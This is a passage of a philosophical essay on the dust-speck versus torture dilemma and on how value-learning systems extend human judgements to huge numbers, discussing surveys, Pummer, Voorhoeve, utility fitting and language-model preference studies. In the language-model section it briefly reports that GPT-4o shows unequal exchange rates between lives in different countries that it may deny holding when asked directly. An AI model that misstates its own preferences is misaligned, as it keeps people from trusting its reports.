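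He is right that a logarithmic scale doesn't imply "no number", but it could still explain the survey answers. Suppose the felt value of helping *n* people is *v*·ln(1+*n*), with *v* at 1,000 for saving a life, 500 for curing a tumour and 1 for curing a cyst. Saving ten lives then has a felt value of 1,000·ln 11. Curing 120 tumours would match it, since ln 121 is twice ln 11. Matching it with cysts would take 11^1000 − 1 cures, or about 10^1,041. Someone who felt this way might well say that no number of cysts was enough, and no real case would involve enough cysts to prove her wrong. To find out whether her feelings have a ceiling, a researcher would have to ask her about numbers like 3^^^3 and make sure that she understood them.

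The experiments on scope insensitivity have a different limitation, which is that most of them vary the number of victims but not the harm. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* points out that this limits their relevance to whether mild discomfort can add up to something worse than extreme suffering. (Value lexicality is the view that no amount of a lesser bad can outweigh a greater one.) Someone who gives far too little weight to the death of the 200,000th bird can still be right that no amount of mild discomfort outweighs torture. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, argues that neither the brain's limited number systems nor people's stronger response to single victims should convince us to distrust these intuitions.

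A recent, broader version of the charge is that people are biased against sums of every kind. For example, they underestimate the size of crowds, but do better if they start with a small part and build up. The spectrum argument also builds up gradually, so perhaps we should trust our judgements at each of its steps more than our reaction to comparing specks and torture directly.

The analogy is weak because we can count a crowd to check that building up helps, but we have no independent measure of harm to check which way of judging it is more accurate. Small steps can also mislead people. If you remove a heap of sand one grain at a time, people may agree at every step that what remains is still a heap.

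### Pummer's argument from hangnails

Even if nobody can imagine a very large number, Pummer argues, intuition can still support the refusal. He compares two years of excruciating torture for one person with very mild hangnail pains that last a minute each, every one of them in a different person. Many people feel that no number of these pains would be worse than the torture. He grants the sceptics that we can't imagine the numbers involved, and asks what we would think if we could. His argument has two premises:

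1. We are justified in believing that, if we could imagine any number of hangnail pains, it would still seem to us that no number of them was worse than the torture.
2. If we are justified in believing this, we have a reason to believe that no number of them is worse.

The second premise is hard for a sceptic to reject. Her only objection was that we judge without being able to imagine the numbers, so she should listen to someone who could imagine them.

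Pummer supports the first premise by extrapolating from numbers we can imagine. A year of one-minute hangnail pains contains about 525,000 of them. He thinks we can imagine that, and even 16 people who each have a year of them. So we can compare the torture with 4 years' worth of hangnail pain, then keep doubling up to 128 years' worth. The torture seems worse every time, and he is as confident of this at 128 years as at 4. If we would change our minds at some number, he argues, our confidence should fall at least a little as we got closer to it. Since it doesn't fall, there is probably no such number. In these examples one person has many of the pains, but he reasons that spreading them among different people would hardly make them seem worse.

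The flaw is that someone who adds up harms would stay just as confident. Suppose she thinks that 10,000 hangnail pains are slightly worse than one second of torture, which Pummer agrees might seem plausible. At that rate, matching two years of torture takes about 630 billion hangnail pains, or 1.2 million years' worth. The 128 years' worth in his last comparison is about 0.01% of that. Pummer suggests that some football fans can imagine a full stadium, but even 60,000 people with a year of hangnail pain each would make up only 5% of the total she needs.

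Comparing many tiny harms with one large harm is like weighing feathers against an elephant. You would be as sure that the elephant outweighs 128 feathers as that it outweighs 4, but that doesn't mean no number of feathers could outweigh it. Pummer says we would presumably lose some confidence as the numbers grew, even if the number at which we changed our minds were very large. But there is no reason to expect the loss to be noticeable.

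Pummer makes a better point in reply to a rival argument. That argument starts with 10,000 hangnail pains against one second of torture and scales up both sides together, to 20,000 against two seconds and so on. Pummer replies that many people lose confidence in the comparison well before they reach numbers they can't imagine. Once the torture lasts for hours, or even minutes, they doubt whether any number of hangnail pains would be worse. At this rate, a minute of torture is matched with 600,000 hangnail pains, which is little more than a year's worth. If people already doubt the comparison there, the size of the number can't be the reason. Similarly, Jacobsson (2019) suggests in *The Repugnant Conclusion and intuitions about large number cases* that Broome may struggle to defend total utilitarianism against versions of the repugnant conclusion with smaller populations.

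But the doubt about longer tortures has another possible explanation. A minute of torture may be much more than sixty times as bad as a second of it, because terror builds up. More than 600,000 hangnail pains would then be needed to outweigh the minute, but some larger number might be enough. Pummer also relies on his impression of how people react rather than on a survey.

Some people feel that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as fifty years of ecstasy. Huemer infers that they judge this way because they fail to grasp how long the mild pleasure could last. If the ecstasy lasts only a second, a thousand years of mild pleasure seems better, and we can grasp both of those durations fairly well.

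If enough hangnail pains can outweigh a second of torture, the refusal to add tiny harms can't depend only on how intense the agony is. It must also depend on how long the agony lasts or what it does to a life. Dale Dorsey sets the threshold at harms that interfere with a person's global life projects. A second of agony needn't do this, but fifty years of torture certainly would. Dorsey then has to say where between the two the interference begins, a difficulty every threshold faces. *Still Lives for Headaches* (Schönherr 2017) rejects both Dorsey's defence of the refusal and Voorhoeve's.

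Pummer claims only that intuition gives some support to the refusal, and he leaves open how strong that support is compared with the arguments for adding up harms. His extrapolation adds little support, but a large number sceptic would find it hard to explain his observation about minutes of torture if a survey confirmed it.

### Choices that depend on the alternatives

If refusing to add tiny harms is a principle, it also needs a rationale. The philosopher Munoz-Dardé proposes that our intuitions about whom to help depend on how far each of us can reasonably make a claim on others, not on how many people are affected. In the dust speck case, this could explain the refusal without assuming that people misjudge the number, since no one could reasonably demand a stranger's torture to spare herself a blink.

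Voorhoeve, whose rationale is also about what each person may ask of others, describes two ways to test whether people reason like this. One is to look for a link between the harms people refuse to count and the harms they think they must accept themselves to save a stranger. Kneer and Viehoff found that this link was weak. The other is to see whether people's choices depend on which options are available.

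His rule can lead to the circular choices described earlier, which prioritize moderate ailments over a life, minor ailments over moderate ones, and the life over minor ailments. Such a circle is impossible on a fixed scale of value, even one with an upper limit.

Kneer and Viehoff asked participants to compare four conditions in pairs. That is the right kind of question, but only 32% of participants accepted that some number of brain tumours could outweigh ten deaths. So at most 32% could have shown the full pattern, which is to let damaged knees outweigh tumours and tumours outweigh deaths, but not let damaged knees outweigh deaths.

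A negative result would be more informative than a positive one. If hardly anyone chose in a circle, it would be difficult to maintain that people follow Voorhoeve's rule. If many people did, that would rule out a fixed scale of value, but their choices could still come from some kind of mistake. Someone might compare numbers when two harms look alike and severity when they look very different, only because those are the differences she notices. She would then choose in the same circle without considering what anyone could reasonably claim.

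Researchers could separate these two groups by showing people their own three choices together. People acting on a principle should keep all three and be able to explain why a minor ailment counts against a moderate one but not against a death. Those who had only followed what caught their attention would probably want to change one.

### Values made for this world

Some people decline to choose between the specks and the torture. They say their values are for use in this world, where they will never affect more than a few billion people, and don't have to cover a number of people that couldn't physically exist. Any account a person gives of her own values is also only a rough model, which can be good enough for every choice she will ever face and still give nonsensical answers about 3^^^3 people.

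Saying that our values have a gap here is a stronger claim than saying that the question is too hard. The forum post *Complexity of value has implications for Torture vs Specks* makes the weaker claim. It argues that five years of torture is easy to compare with fifty, because they are different amounts of the same thing, but that comparing torture with specks would require understanding human values in all their complexity. Nobody has that understanding, so we should be less confident of any answer. Other participants objected that the post didn't connect complexity to this dilemma in particular, and that very complicated values can still put every outcome on a single scale. The author also believes that there is a correct way to reason about human values that we haven't found. On that view the dilemma has an answer we don't know, whereas a gap in our values would mean it has no answer.

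The obvious objection to the idea that our values have a gap is that it's hard to say where the gap would begin. Nearly everyone agrees that a billion specks are worse than a million. They can justify this by the principle that more pains are worse, other things being equal, which has no upper limit and which, as Pummer notes, people can apply without imagining a large number. It would be very strange if extra victims stopped mattering once they outnumbered the atoms in the universe.

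The dilemma doesn't need a physically impossible number of people either. If the torture is as bad as eight quadrillion specks, as the rough calculation suggested, the populations of a million Earths would be enough, though that scenario is fanciful.

Someone who thinks our values have a gap can accept all of this. Her values may settle which of two numbers of specks is worse, but not how specks compare with torture. The uncertainty also doesn't have to begin at one particular number of specks.

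Suppose that everything she has ever felt, said and done fits equally well with all three curves for adding up small harms in the earlier example (linear, logarithmic and bounded), where one great harm counts as 10. At 500 victims, the great harm is worse on all three curves, so her values determine the answer. From 1,001 victims to about 10^434, the small harms are worse only on the linear curve. Beyond that, they are also worse on the logarithmic curve, but they never become worse on the bounded one. Her values therefore don't determine an answer at 3^^^3, even though more victims are worse than fewer on every curve. With thousands of candidate curves instead of three, agreement among them would fade gradually, as it does among people judging whether someone is tall.

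This answers the objection, but it also changes the original claim. The disagreement in the example begins just after 1,000 victims, so physical impossibility does not explain it. If our values have such a gap, it probably affects real choices governments make about large populations, as well as the dust speck case.

It would also make the spectrum argument harder to assess, because some of its steps would hold on one curve and fail on another. Broome (2025) argues in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy* that spectrum arguments are sometimes invalid for a separate reason, which he calls the Continuum Fallacy.

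A chain of small steps can fail if the steps keep shrinking. If severity falls from 1 to 0.75, then to 0.625, then to 0.5625, and so on, it keeps falling but never gets below 0.5. So you could believe that more victims can always make up for a small enough reduction in severity, and still deny that such reductions ever lead from torture to a speck. The version of the argument with a fixed 1% reduction avoids this problem, since it reaches the speck in about 2,750 steps. But it requires you to accept the full 1% reduction every time, and someone who believes in a threshold will refuse the step that crosses it.

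### Whether moral facts depend on our attitudes

The implications of each diagnosis depend partly on whether there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, everyone could be wrong about the specks. If people refuse because they can't grasp the number, their refusal isn't evidence that they're right, though they may be right by luck. If they refuse on principle, the principle may be false however consistently they follow it.

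Huemer, who defends objective comparisons of value, assumes that intuitions give us some initial justification for believing what seems true. He lists signs that an intuition needs revising, such as that it conflicts with firmer and more widely shared intuitions, that a known bias may explain it, or that no satisfactory theory supports it. He applies these tests to the repugnant conclusion, but someone could also apply them to the refusal to add up the specks. The refusal does badly on the first test because it conflicts with the steps of the spectrum argument. How it does on the others depends on whether you find Voorhoeve's objection and theory convincing.

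If moral facts are independent of us, the dilemma has an answer even if a gap in our values keeps us from using them to find it, unless the facts are themselves indeterminate.

Suppose instead that people's attitudes determine what is right, perhaps the attitudes they would have if they were well informed and had thought carefully. On this view, a refusal is an error only if it conflicts with something else the person accepts or would accept. That may often be the case. Slovic and Västfjäll call it a misperception to value each additional life less than the one before, because every life is equally important, and most people would agree. Someone who agrees but refuses only because the ten-thousandth victim feels less important than the first is wrong by her own standards. But if she would still refuse after grasping how large 3^^^3 is and hearing all the arguments, her refusal is not an error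 on this view. Broome's comparison with bridges also fits less well, because whether a bridge stands doesn't depend on what engineers think.

If our attitudes determine what is right, a gap in them is also more serious. When they don't settle how specks compare with torture, there is no further fact to discover, and anyone who picks an answer is deciding what to value from now on.

It also matters whose attitudes count. In the discussion of *Complexity of value has implications for Torture vs Specks*, a participant pointed out that the 3^^^3 people may have preferences about how you choose, and that most of them are probably not utilitarians. If nearly all of them would rather blink away a speck than have someone tortured for their sake, a utilitarian who wants to satisfy people's preferences could choose the torture only by claiming to understand morality better than they do. That is an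 awkward claim for someone guided by their preferences.

### Observations that would separate the diagnoses

If people refuse because they misjudge the numbers, they should refuse less often as they understand the numbers better. Researchers could test this by teaching people how a tower of exponents grows, having them compare 3^^^3 specks with a thousand specks, and then asking them to choose between the specks and the torture. The little evidence that exists doesn't support this explanation. Kneer and Viehoff found no link between refusing and either education or enjoyment of hard thinking, though neither measures how well someone grasps large numbers.

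If people refuse on principle, they should do so in every case that the principle covers. *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020) uses a similar standard. It argues that the conclusion's repugnance is reliable evidence only if every instance seems repugnant, and that some instances don't. *Mediocre masses are not what's repugnant* describes a variant in which the usual intuition reverses. The post infers that people must be reacting to something other than population size and the value of each life, such as the loss of life's best moments.

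Speed limits offer a similar test of the refusal to add up small harms. Huemer, following Norcross, notes that lower limits would save lives and cause only inconvenience, yet few people want drastically lower limits. Someone who says that no amount of inconvenience can outweigh a death, but is happy with the current limit, can't be applying that principle everywhere. She may have a narrower principle about victims we can identify in advance, or she may never have considered the two judgements together. Asking her about a speed limit that was certain to kill one particular person would help show which is true.

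If our values have a gap here, people's answers should be unstable. Someone whose values don't settle the question may answer differently next month, or when the wording changes, without feeling that she has corrected a mistake. The large differences between surveys don't show that any one person's answer is unstable, because the surveys asked different people different questions. To test for that, researchers would have to ask the same people the same question several times.

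They could also vary the order in which people hear the arguments. People who hear the spectrum argument first might choose the torture, while people who first hear a description of the victim might spare her. If neither group changed its mind after hearing the rest, it would be hard to believe that either had discovered what it valued all along.

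## What a machine can and cannot learn about unprecedented cases from human judgements

A person whose values don't settle the dust speck case can decline to answer, but a machine that acts on what it has learned about people's values often can't, because the usual way of learning them scores every outcome, including outcomes nobody has judged. How much to trust those scores depends on where they come from.

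### From choices to scores

In value learning, people make choices or give ratings, and a program fits a function that scores outcomes so that the scores match these judgements as closely as possible. The machine then uses the function to rank new outcomes.

The fitting has to allow for noise, since people sometimes answer the same question differently on different days. One standard method gives each outcome a bell curve of possible scores instead of a single number. If outcomes *x* and *y* have average scores μ(*x*) and μ(*y*), and variances σ²(*x*) and σ²(*y*), the chance that someone picks *x* is

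P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ).

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the gap between two outcomes, measured in units of noise, into the probability that people pick the better one. With no gap, they pick each outcome half the time, and with a gap of one unit, they pick the better one 84% of the time. So if 84 people in 100 would rather sprain a wrist than break it, the program puts the two injuries one unit apart. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) used this method to study the preferences of language models, but it works the same way for people.

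A list of scores covers only the outcomes on the list, so to score any others the function has to use features of the outcome, such as how many people suffer and how badly. A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from what people do rather than what they say, and infers the goals that would best explain their behaviour.

How much the machine has to learn depends on its job. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Spotify, which predicts fairly well whether you will like a band you have never heard. It only has to rank music, it has data from a huge number of other listeners, and if it gets a song wrong, you skip it. The post *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the other extreme, which is learning a function that captures everything people care about. Only this kind of learning requires an answer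 about 3^^^3 specks. A machine that pursued such a function could do better for people than they could do for themselves, whereas one that imitates them can at best match them.

The post sets practical limits aside and assumes that researchers could put someone in any simulated situation, with false memories of how she got there, and watch what she does. One commenter objected that people with different life experiences end up with different values, so the simulations wouldn't reveal one consistent set. A simpler problem with the specks is that no simulation could let a human mind take in 3^^^3 people.

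A program that gives each outcome one fixed score cannot match choices that run in a circle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. It will treat them as noise. Voorhoeve's version of partial aggregation recommends such choices, so the program cannot learn it from any set of human judgements unless its designers let an outcome's score depend on the alternatives.

### Two rules that fit the same answers

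Suppose that fifty years of torture count as 1, and that a program is considering two rules for how bad it is when *n* people each get a speck of dust in the eye:

- **Rule A:** 10^−9·*n*
- **Rule B:** 0.01(1 − e^(−*n*/10^7))

Under rule A, each speck is a billionth as bad as the torture, however many specks there are. Rule B gives almost the same total when there are few specks, but its total never exceeds a hundredth of the badness of the torture.

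| Number of specks | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 (lower by 0.005%) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00095 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.006 |
| 10^9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10^12 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

At a million specks, the rules differ by about 5%. At 10^12, the specks are as bad as a thousand tortures under rule A but only a hundredth as bad as one torture under rule B. A machine using rule A would have one person tortured to prevent more than a billion specks, while one using rule B wouldn't do so for any number of specks.

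Most questions you might ask people can't distinguish between the rules. Both rules predict that people will spare one person from the torture when the alternative is any number of specks up to a million, and that they will say a million specks are worse than a thousand. To tell the rules apart, you need a case where their predictions differ, such as a million specks against an injury to one person that counts as 0.000975. The specks are worse under rule A, but the injury is worse under rule B.

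But nobody can judge harms that precisely. Suppose people's comparisons are typically off by a factor of two. Applied to the logarithms of the scores, the formula then predicts that about 51% of people will call the specks worse if rule A describes their values, and about 49% if rule B does. You would need roughly 1,200 answers to distinguish a difference that small from chance. With a thousand specks and a correspondingly milder injury, you would need more than a billion. Collecting more judgements about familiar numbers of people therefore hardly helps to tell the two rules apart.

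Even these figures are right only if people's errors cancel out. If the wording of the question leads everyone to understate the larger number by 5%, people who hold rule A will answer like people who hold rule B, and collecting more answers will not reveal the error. In Damschroder's survey, changing the wording had an effect far larger than 5%.

Programs that fit functions are often built to favor simpler ones, to avoid fitting noise. Rule A has one constant to estimate and rule B has two, so a program built this way would probably adopt rule A and choose the torture. It would do so because straight lines are simple, not because of anything it had learned about people.

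The usual check on a fitted function wouldn't expose the problem either. Researchers hold back some of the answers and see whether the function predicts them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that functions fitted to the choices of seven language models predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, but those choices came from the same four subjects as the choices used for fitting: religion, animals, countries and policy. A check like this shows how well a function fills gaps between known cases. Rules A and B would both pass it if the known cases stopped at a million specks.

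### Whether a refusal is a value or a mistake

You could try to avoid this problem by asking people directly about 10^12 specks. Suppose they answer reliably and say the torture is still worse. Rule B fits that answer and rule A doesn't, so the program adopts rule B.

The machine might still be wrong about what people value. A woman might have values that follow rule A but misjudge large numbers, so that she responds to *n* specks as if there were only 10^7(1 − e^(−*n*/10^7)), which never exceeds ten million. Putting that number into rule A gives 10^−9 × 10^7(1 − e^(−*n*/10^7)), which is rule B. So in every case, including 3^^^3 specks, she will make the same choice as someone whose values follow rule B. A helpful machine should correct her and defer to the other person, but their choices don't show which is which.

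Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this difficulty is completely general. They call whatever turns a person's values into behaviour, including her biases and mistakes, her planner. A machine that observes her has to work out both her values and her planner, but it sees only the behaviour they produce together. The proof holds even if the machine knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

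Their first theorem is that any values are compatible with any behaviour. The one-line proof pairs whatever values you attribute to a person with a planner that ignores values and just produces the behaviour you observed.

That planner looks like a cheat, and you might expect a preference for simple explanations to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't. They consider three contrived explanations of a person's behaviour:

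- She values nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and her planner always picks the action she values most.
- She values avoiding exactly what she does, and her planner always picks the action she values least.

Here, the complexity of an explanation means the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Feeding an explanation's values into its planner reproduces the behaviour, so an explanation that fits can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each contrived explanation consists of that description plus a few lines of code, which makes it almost as short as any explanation can be.

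Simplicity isn't enough even to distinguish sensible values from their opposites. Reversing both the values and the planner in a sensible explanation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The woman who spares the one person from torture might then want as much suffering as possible and be extremely bad at getting it. This explanation is only slightly longer than the sensible one.

The proofs depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the contrived ones because it has to contain a lot of detail about human error. For example, people will pay more or less for something after seeing an irrelevant number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also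 disagree about which choices are rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument, so a description of behaviour doesn't settle whose view of rationality to use.

A result by Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever a machine does, there is some set of values by which its behaviour falls short of the best possible by at least half as much as the worst possible behaviour would. The machine can't rule out that set of values, because every set fits the evidence.

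Machines may still be able to learn what people value. People work out each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, and that designers will have to build some of these "normative assumptions" into a machine.

Some of these assumptions are easy to accept. If you assume that people usually try to get what they want and often succeed, you can dismiss the idea that the woman secretly loves suffering. But this assumption doesn't help with the specks, because someone who misjudges the number and someone who holds rule B are both trying to choose the lesser harm. You need a narrower assumption for that, such as that people's answers reflect their values better once they understand the numbers involved. This seems right for a million or a billion, which people can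 learn to understand by comparison with smaller numbers. It is less useful if nobody can understand 3^^^3 well enough to give an informed answer.

Many programs instead assume that people's mistakes are random. In the most common version, people pick an option with a probability that grows exponentially with its value. That works tolerably for slips, but when people misjudge large numbers, they nearly always respond too weakly. A program that expects random errors will record this weak response as part of their values. According to the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, a machine needs a good model of human mistakes if it is to do better than humans. For the specks, building that model would require settling whether refusing to add them up is a mistake, and philosophers disagree about that.

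### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx is more optimistic about new cases. He grants that people's actions can show only a small part of what they care about. He has never had a scorpion in his bedroom, so he has never run from one there, but he doesn't want one. A machine could match his values perfectly on everything he has demonstrated and still be wrong about the scorpion. He calls this the value generalization problem, and he thinks it gets worse as machines become more powerful, because they can cause more outcomes that nobody has encountered.

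His solution starts from how easily people do this for each other. He doesn't know Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin wants a scorpion-free bedroom too. He infers this from other things the cousin must care about, such as staying healthy. People want many things for the sake of something else. If a machine learns these connections, it can predict what someone would think of an outcome by working out how it affects the things they care about more fundamentally.

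He gives a formula for this. The value of an outcome *o* is

V(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*),

where *r*(*o*) is the value that *o* has in itself, and Impact(*o*, *x*) is how much *o* changes the expected value of some further outcome *x*. Suppose that Miriam counts having the flu as −100 and that a vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%. If being vaccinated has no value in itself, its value to her is 0.06 × 100, or 6. A machine that sees her get the vaccine can also reason backwards and infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

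This method should work well for many unprecedented catastrophes. People's choices have never shown how they feel about an engineered plague, but anyone who knows that people want to live can predict how they would feel. De Font-Reaulx supports the method with examples and brain research, but he doesn't test it on a working system.

It doesn't help with the dust speck case, because Yudkowsky stipulated that the specks have no further consequences. Every Impact term is then zero, and the answer depends entirely on *r*(*o*), the badness of 3^^^3 specks in themselves, which rules A and B disagree about.

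The formula also uses the person's own beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should help someone smoke who wants to only because he thinks it is harmless. This is much the same question as whether to correct someone who refuses to add up specks because she has misjudged how many there are.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, made a similar criticism of functions that only record what people prefer. In his example, American law traditionally held that a landowner also owned all the air above his land, with no upper limit. Once aeroplanes arrived, this would have made every flight a trespass on the properties below. Congress declared the air a public highway, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld its decision. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because landowners lost little and a new kind of travel became possible.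 A machine given only the fact that people preferred unlimited ownership couldn't have worked this out without the reasons for that preference.

If people knew why a second speck makes things worse, a machine could use their reasons to extend the judgement. If they care about each person's discomfort equally, their reason applies to every further speck, but it may not if they care about what one person could reasonably ask of another. Most people have never had to choose between these reasons in ordinary life, so they may make up an explanation on the spot when asked.

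Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that people have come to associate with good and bad feelings because of past rewards. A machine that used this definition would judge an outcome by how people feel about it. This would capture much of what people care about in ordinary life, but feelings are a poor guide to numbers, and the machine would tend to share that weakness. To add up harms as rule A does, it would need some further reason to rely on calculation over feeling.

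### How trained systems extend what they have learned

Researchers can study how machines handle ambiguous evidence by giving them examples that fit two rules, then testing them on a case where the rules give different answers. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models this way. Each model read about a user who, for example, always chose an AI assistant that avoided harm and used formal language over one that was fair and used informal language. The model then had to predict whether the same user would choose harm avoidance with informal language or fairness with formal language.

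A model that attributed the user's choices to the moral value would pick the first option, and one that attributed them to the style would pick the second. The models followed the moral value in only 30% of about 105,000 predictions, and every model did so less than half the time. Larger models were, if anything, slightly less likely to follow the value than smaller ones from the same family.

Showing the models 40 examples instead of a handful made almost no difference, as you would expect, since each example fits both explanations equally well. Telling the models outright to go by the deeper value raised the rate only to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The rate varied more between values, reaching 51% when the user's preferred value was tradition.

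This is weaker evidence of failure than the 30% suggests. If someone has chosen formal language 40 times in a row, it is reasonable to predict that she will choose it again, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that a model shouldn't always predict the choice that matches the value. When they checked their materials, people predicted the intended choice in 91% of cases, but those people had been told which value the user preferred, whereas the models had the harder task of inferring it from examples. The models did well when told which values the options expressed. None of the nine models is more recent than April 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

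The result still shows that a model can settle on one explanation when the evidence doesn't favour either. In ordinary life, reducing total suffering and helping whoever suffers most usually lead to the same choice, just as value and style did in the experiment. A model trained on such choices could apply either principle to new cases, and its developers wouldn't find out which until they tested it on a case where the two lead to different choices.

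In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied much simpler systems, whose whole training history they controlled. They used rewards to train small programs to navigate a maze to an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some programs then learned to reach a second kind of object. Brown and Young then tested each program in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen. They recorded which object it reached first in 100 attempts at each pair.

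The programs' choices followed patterns, even though nothing in the training determined what they should do with these pairs. For each program, the researchers used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score. These scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did. Programs that had learned two goals still tended to head for objects that shared features with the first goal, and the order of the goals sometimes made a large difference.

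Brown and Young could also predict much of this behaviour from the training history. In their model, training on one object raises the value of other objects in proportion to their similarity to it, and that similarity depends on how the program's network processes features. A version they fitted only to programs with one goal also predicted the choices of programs with two.

So a system can extend its goals in an orderly and predictable way for reasons unrelated to what its trainers wanted. The programs relied on shape partly because networks of this type generally do, and a different kind of network might have relied on colour. Likewise, a machine would give coherent answers about 10^12 specks whether it had learned rule A or rule B. The experiment used only one type of network in one kind of maze, and it varied the kind of object rather than the amount, so it doesn't show how a system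 trained on small quantities would treat enormous ones.

### How language models weigh numbers

Language models learn from human writing, and many also learn from human ratings, so they already extend human judgements to new cases. To study how they do it, Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs from 500 described outcomes, then used the formula for noisy choices to fit a score to each outcome. The larger models chose more consistently. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle, in which the model preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

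The researchers then asked about different quantities of goods, such as lives saved in different countries. For each good *X*, they fitted the curve U(*N*) = *a*·ln(*N*) + *b* to the scores of *N* units. The quantities at which two goods have the same score give the exchange rate between them. They found that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, although it may deny such a preference if someone asks it directly.

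These exchange rates compare numbers of one good with numbers of another, whereas the dust speck case requires comparing the severity of a harm with the number of people who suffer it. Fitting the same logarithmic curve to specks would imply that 3^^^3 of them outweigh the torture. But that would follow from the choice of a logarithm, since a curve that levels off only at very large numbers could fit the same answers equally well.

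The logarithm may not describe how much the models value each extra life. The distance between two scores depends on how consistently a model picks one outcome over the other. If a model picks 20 lives over 10 as reliably as it picks 200 over 100, and the noise is the same throughout, the formula puts both pairs the same distance apart. That produces a logarithmic curve even if the model values every life equally. The exchange rates don't have this problem, because they depend only on where two scores are equal. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' scores for gambles came close to the average score of the possible results, which suggests that the distances reflect, at least in part, how much more a model values one outcome than another. But they didn't test this on numbers of lives.

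Other researchers doubt that the models have stable exchange rates. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same kind of choice during different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The broad ranking of outcomes stayed much the same, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A model that traded ten lives for one in one task might trade four for one, or 25 for one, in another. A shift of this size wouldn't matter at 10^12 specks, where rules A and B differ by a factor of 100,000, but at a million specks it would hide the 5% difference that a program needs to detect.

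A single set of scores may also be the wrong way to describe preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether inconsistent choices are just noise around one fixed ranking, and finds patterns that noise doesn't explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stay the same. This is compatible with the 94.4% success rate on held-out choices, because the remaining choices could still follow a pattern. For moral choices, the pattern might come from a principle like partial aggregation or from a bias, and the choices alone won't show which.

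The same problem arises when a model estimates someone else's preferences. Some AI agents learn a person's preferences by asking a language model how much that person would pay for something. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with flights, apartments and hotels. If a model estimates that someone would pay $200 for one room and $150 for another, it should also estimate that she would pay $50 to swap the second for the first. The paper found large and persistent departures from this consistency, and concluded that no single function could faithfully summarise a model's answers. If models can't consistently estimate what someone would pay for a hotel room, there is little reason to rely on their estimates of how she would weigh specks against torture.

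How researchers ask for a rating can also change the shape of the curve. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50, and fitted curves in which the rating grows in proportion to the amount raised to a power ρ. When the two models that did every version of the task rated each amount separately, ρ was between about 0.16 and 0.20, so a sum ten times as large raised the rating by only about half. When they rated all the amounts together, ρ was between 0.87 and 0.98, so a sum ten times as large multiplied the rating by seven to ten.

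People also respond more to quantities when they can compare them, as with the music dictionaries. These ratings concern small sums of money, not victims, and don't show that the models feel anything. But a program that learned from the separate ratings would give amounts hardly any weight, while one that learned from the joint ratings would weight them almost in proportion.

Neither kind of rating can show what happens at extreme numbers, because the scale stops at 50. If someone rates fifty years of torture at −50, she can't rate 10^12 specks as a thousand times worse. A program that treats her ratings as direct measurements of badness will learn that badness has a ceiling, as it does under rule B, whether or not she believes that.

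## Methods for extending learned values to unprecedented cases

Human judgements about familiar numbers of specks fit both rule A, under which total harm keeps growing, and rule B, under which it levels off. A program that has to pick one straight away may do so for a bad reason. It could instead detect that a case is unlike those it learned its values from, keep several rules that fit the familiar cases, and then choose among them. Stuart Armstrong has been developing an approach of this kind since about 2020.

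### When a concept stops applying

*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer that Armstrong co-wrote, uses the concept of death to explain the problem. Before the twentieth century, death meant that the heart had stopped. This was easy to check, and the other signs of death reliably came with it. Then surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have her walking the next day. A police robot that still used the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Doctors now generally define death by the loss of brain function, and would have to change the definition again if anyone learned to rebuild brains.

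Armstrong uses the term model splintering for what happens when the concepts in which someone stated a goal stop applying clearly in a new situation. In his view, nearly every concept outside mathematics stands for a bundle of features that usually occur together, and the concept splinters when those features stop occurring together. His remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept is something people value, he and his colleague Rebecca Gorman call the problem value splintering and the remedy value extrapolation.

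Machine learning researchers use the term underspecification for cases where several fitted models predict equally well. Splintering may be the point at which the difference between those models starts to matter. Rules A and B always differed, but nobody could have told them apart until the number of specks reached the millions.

The method has three steps:

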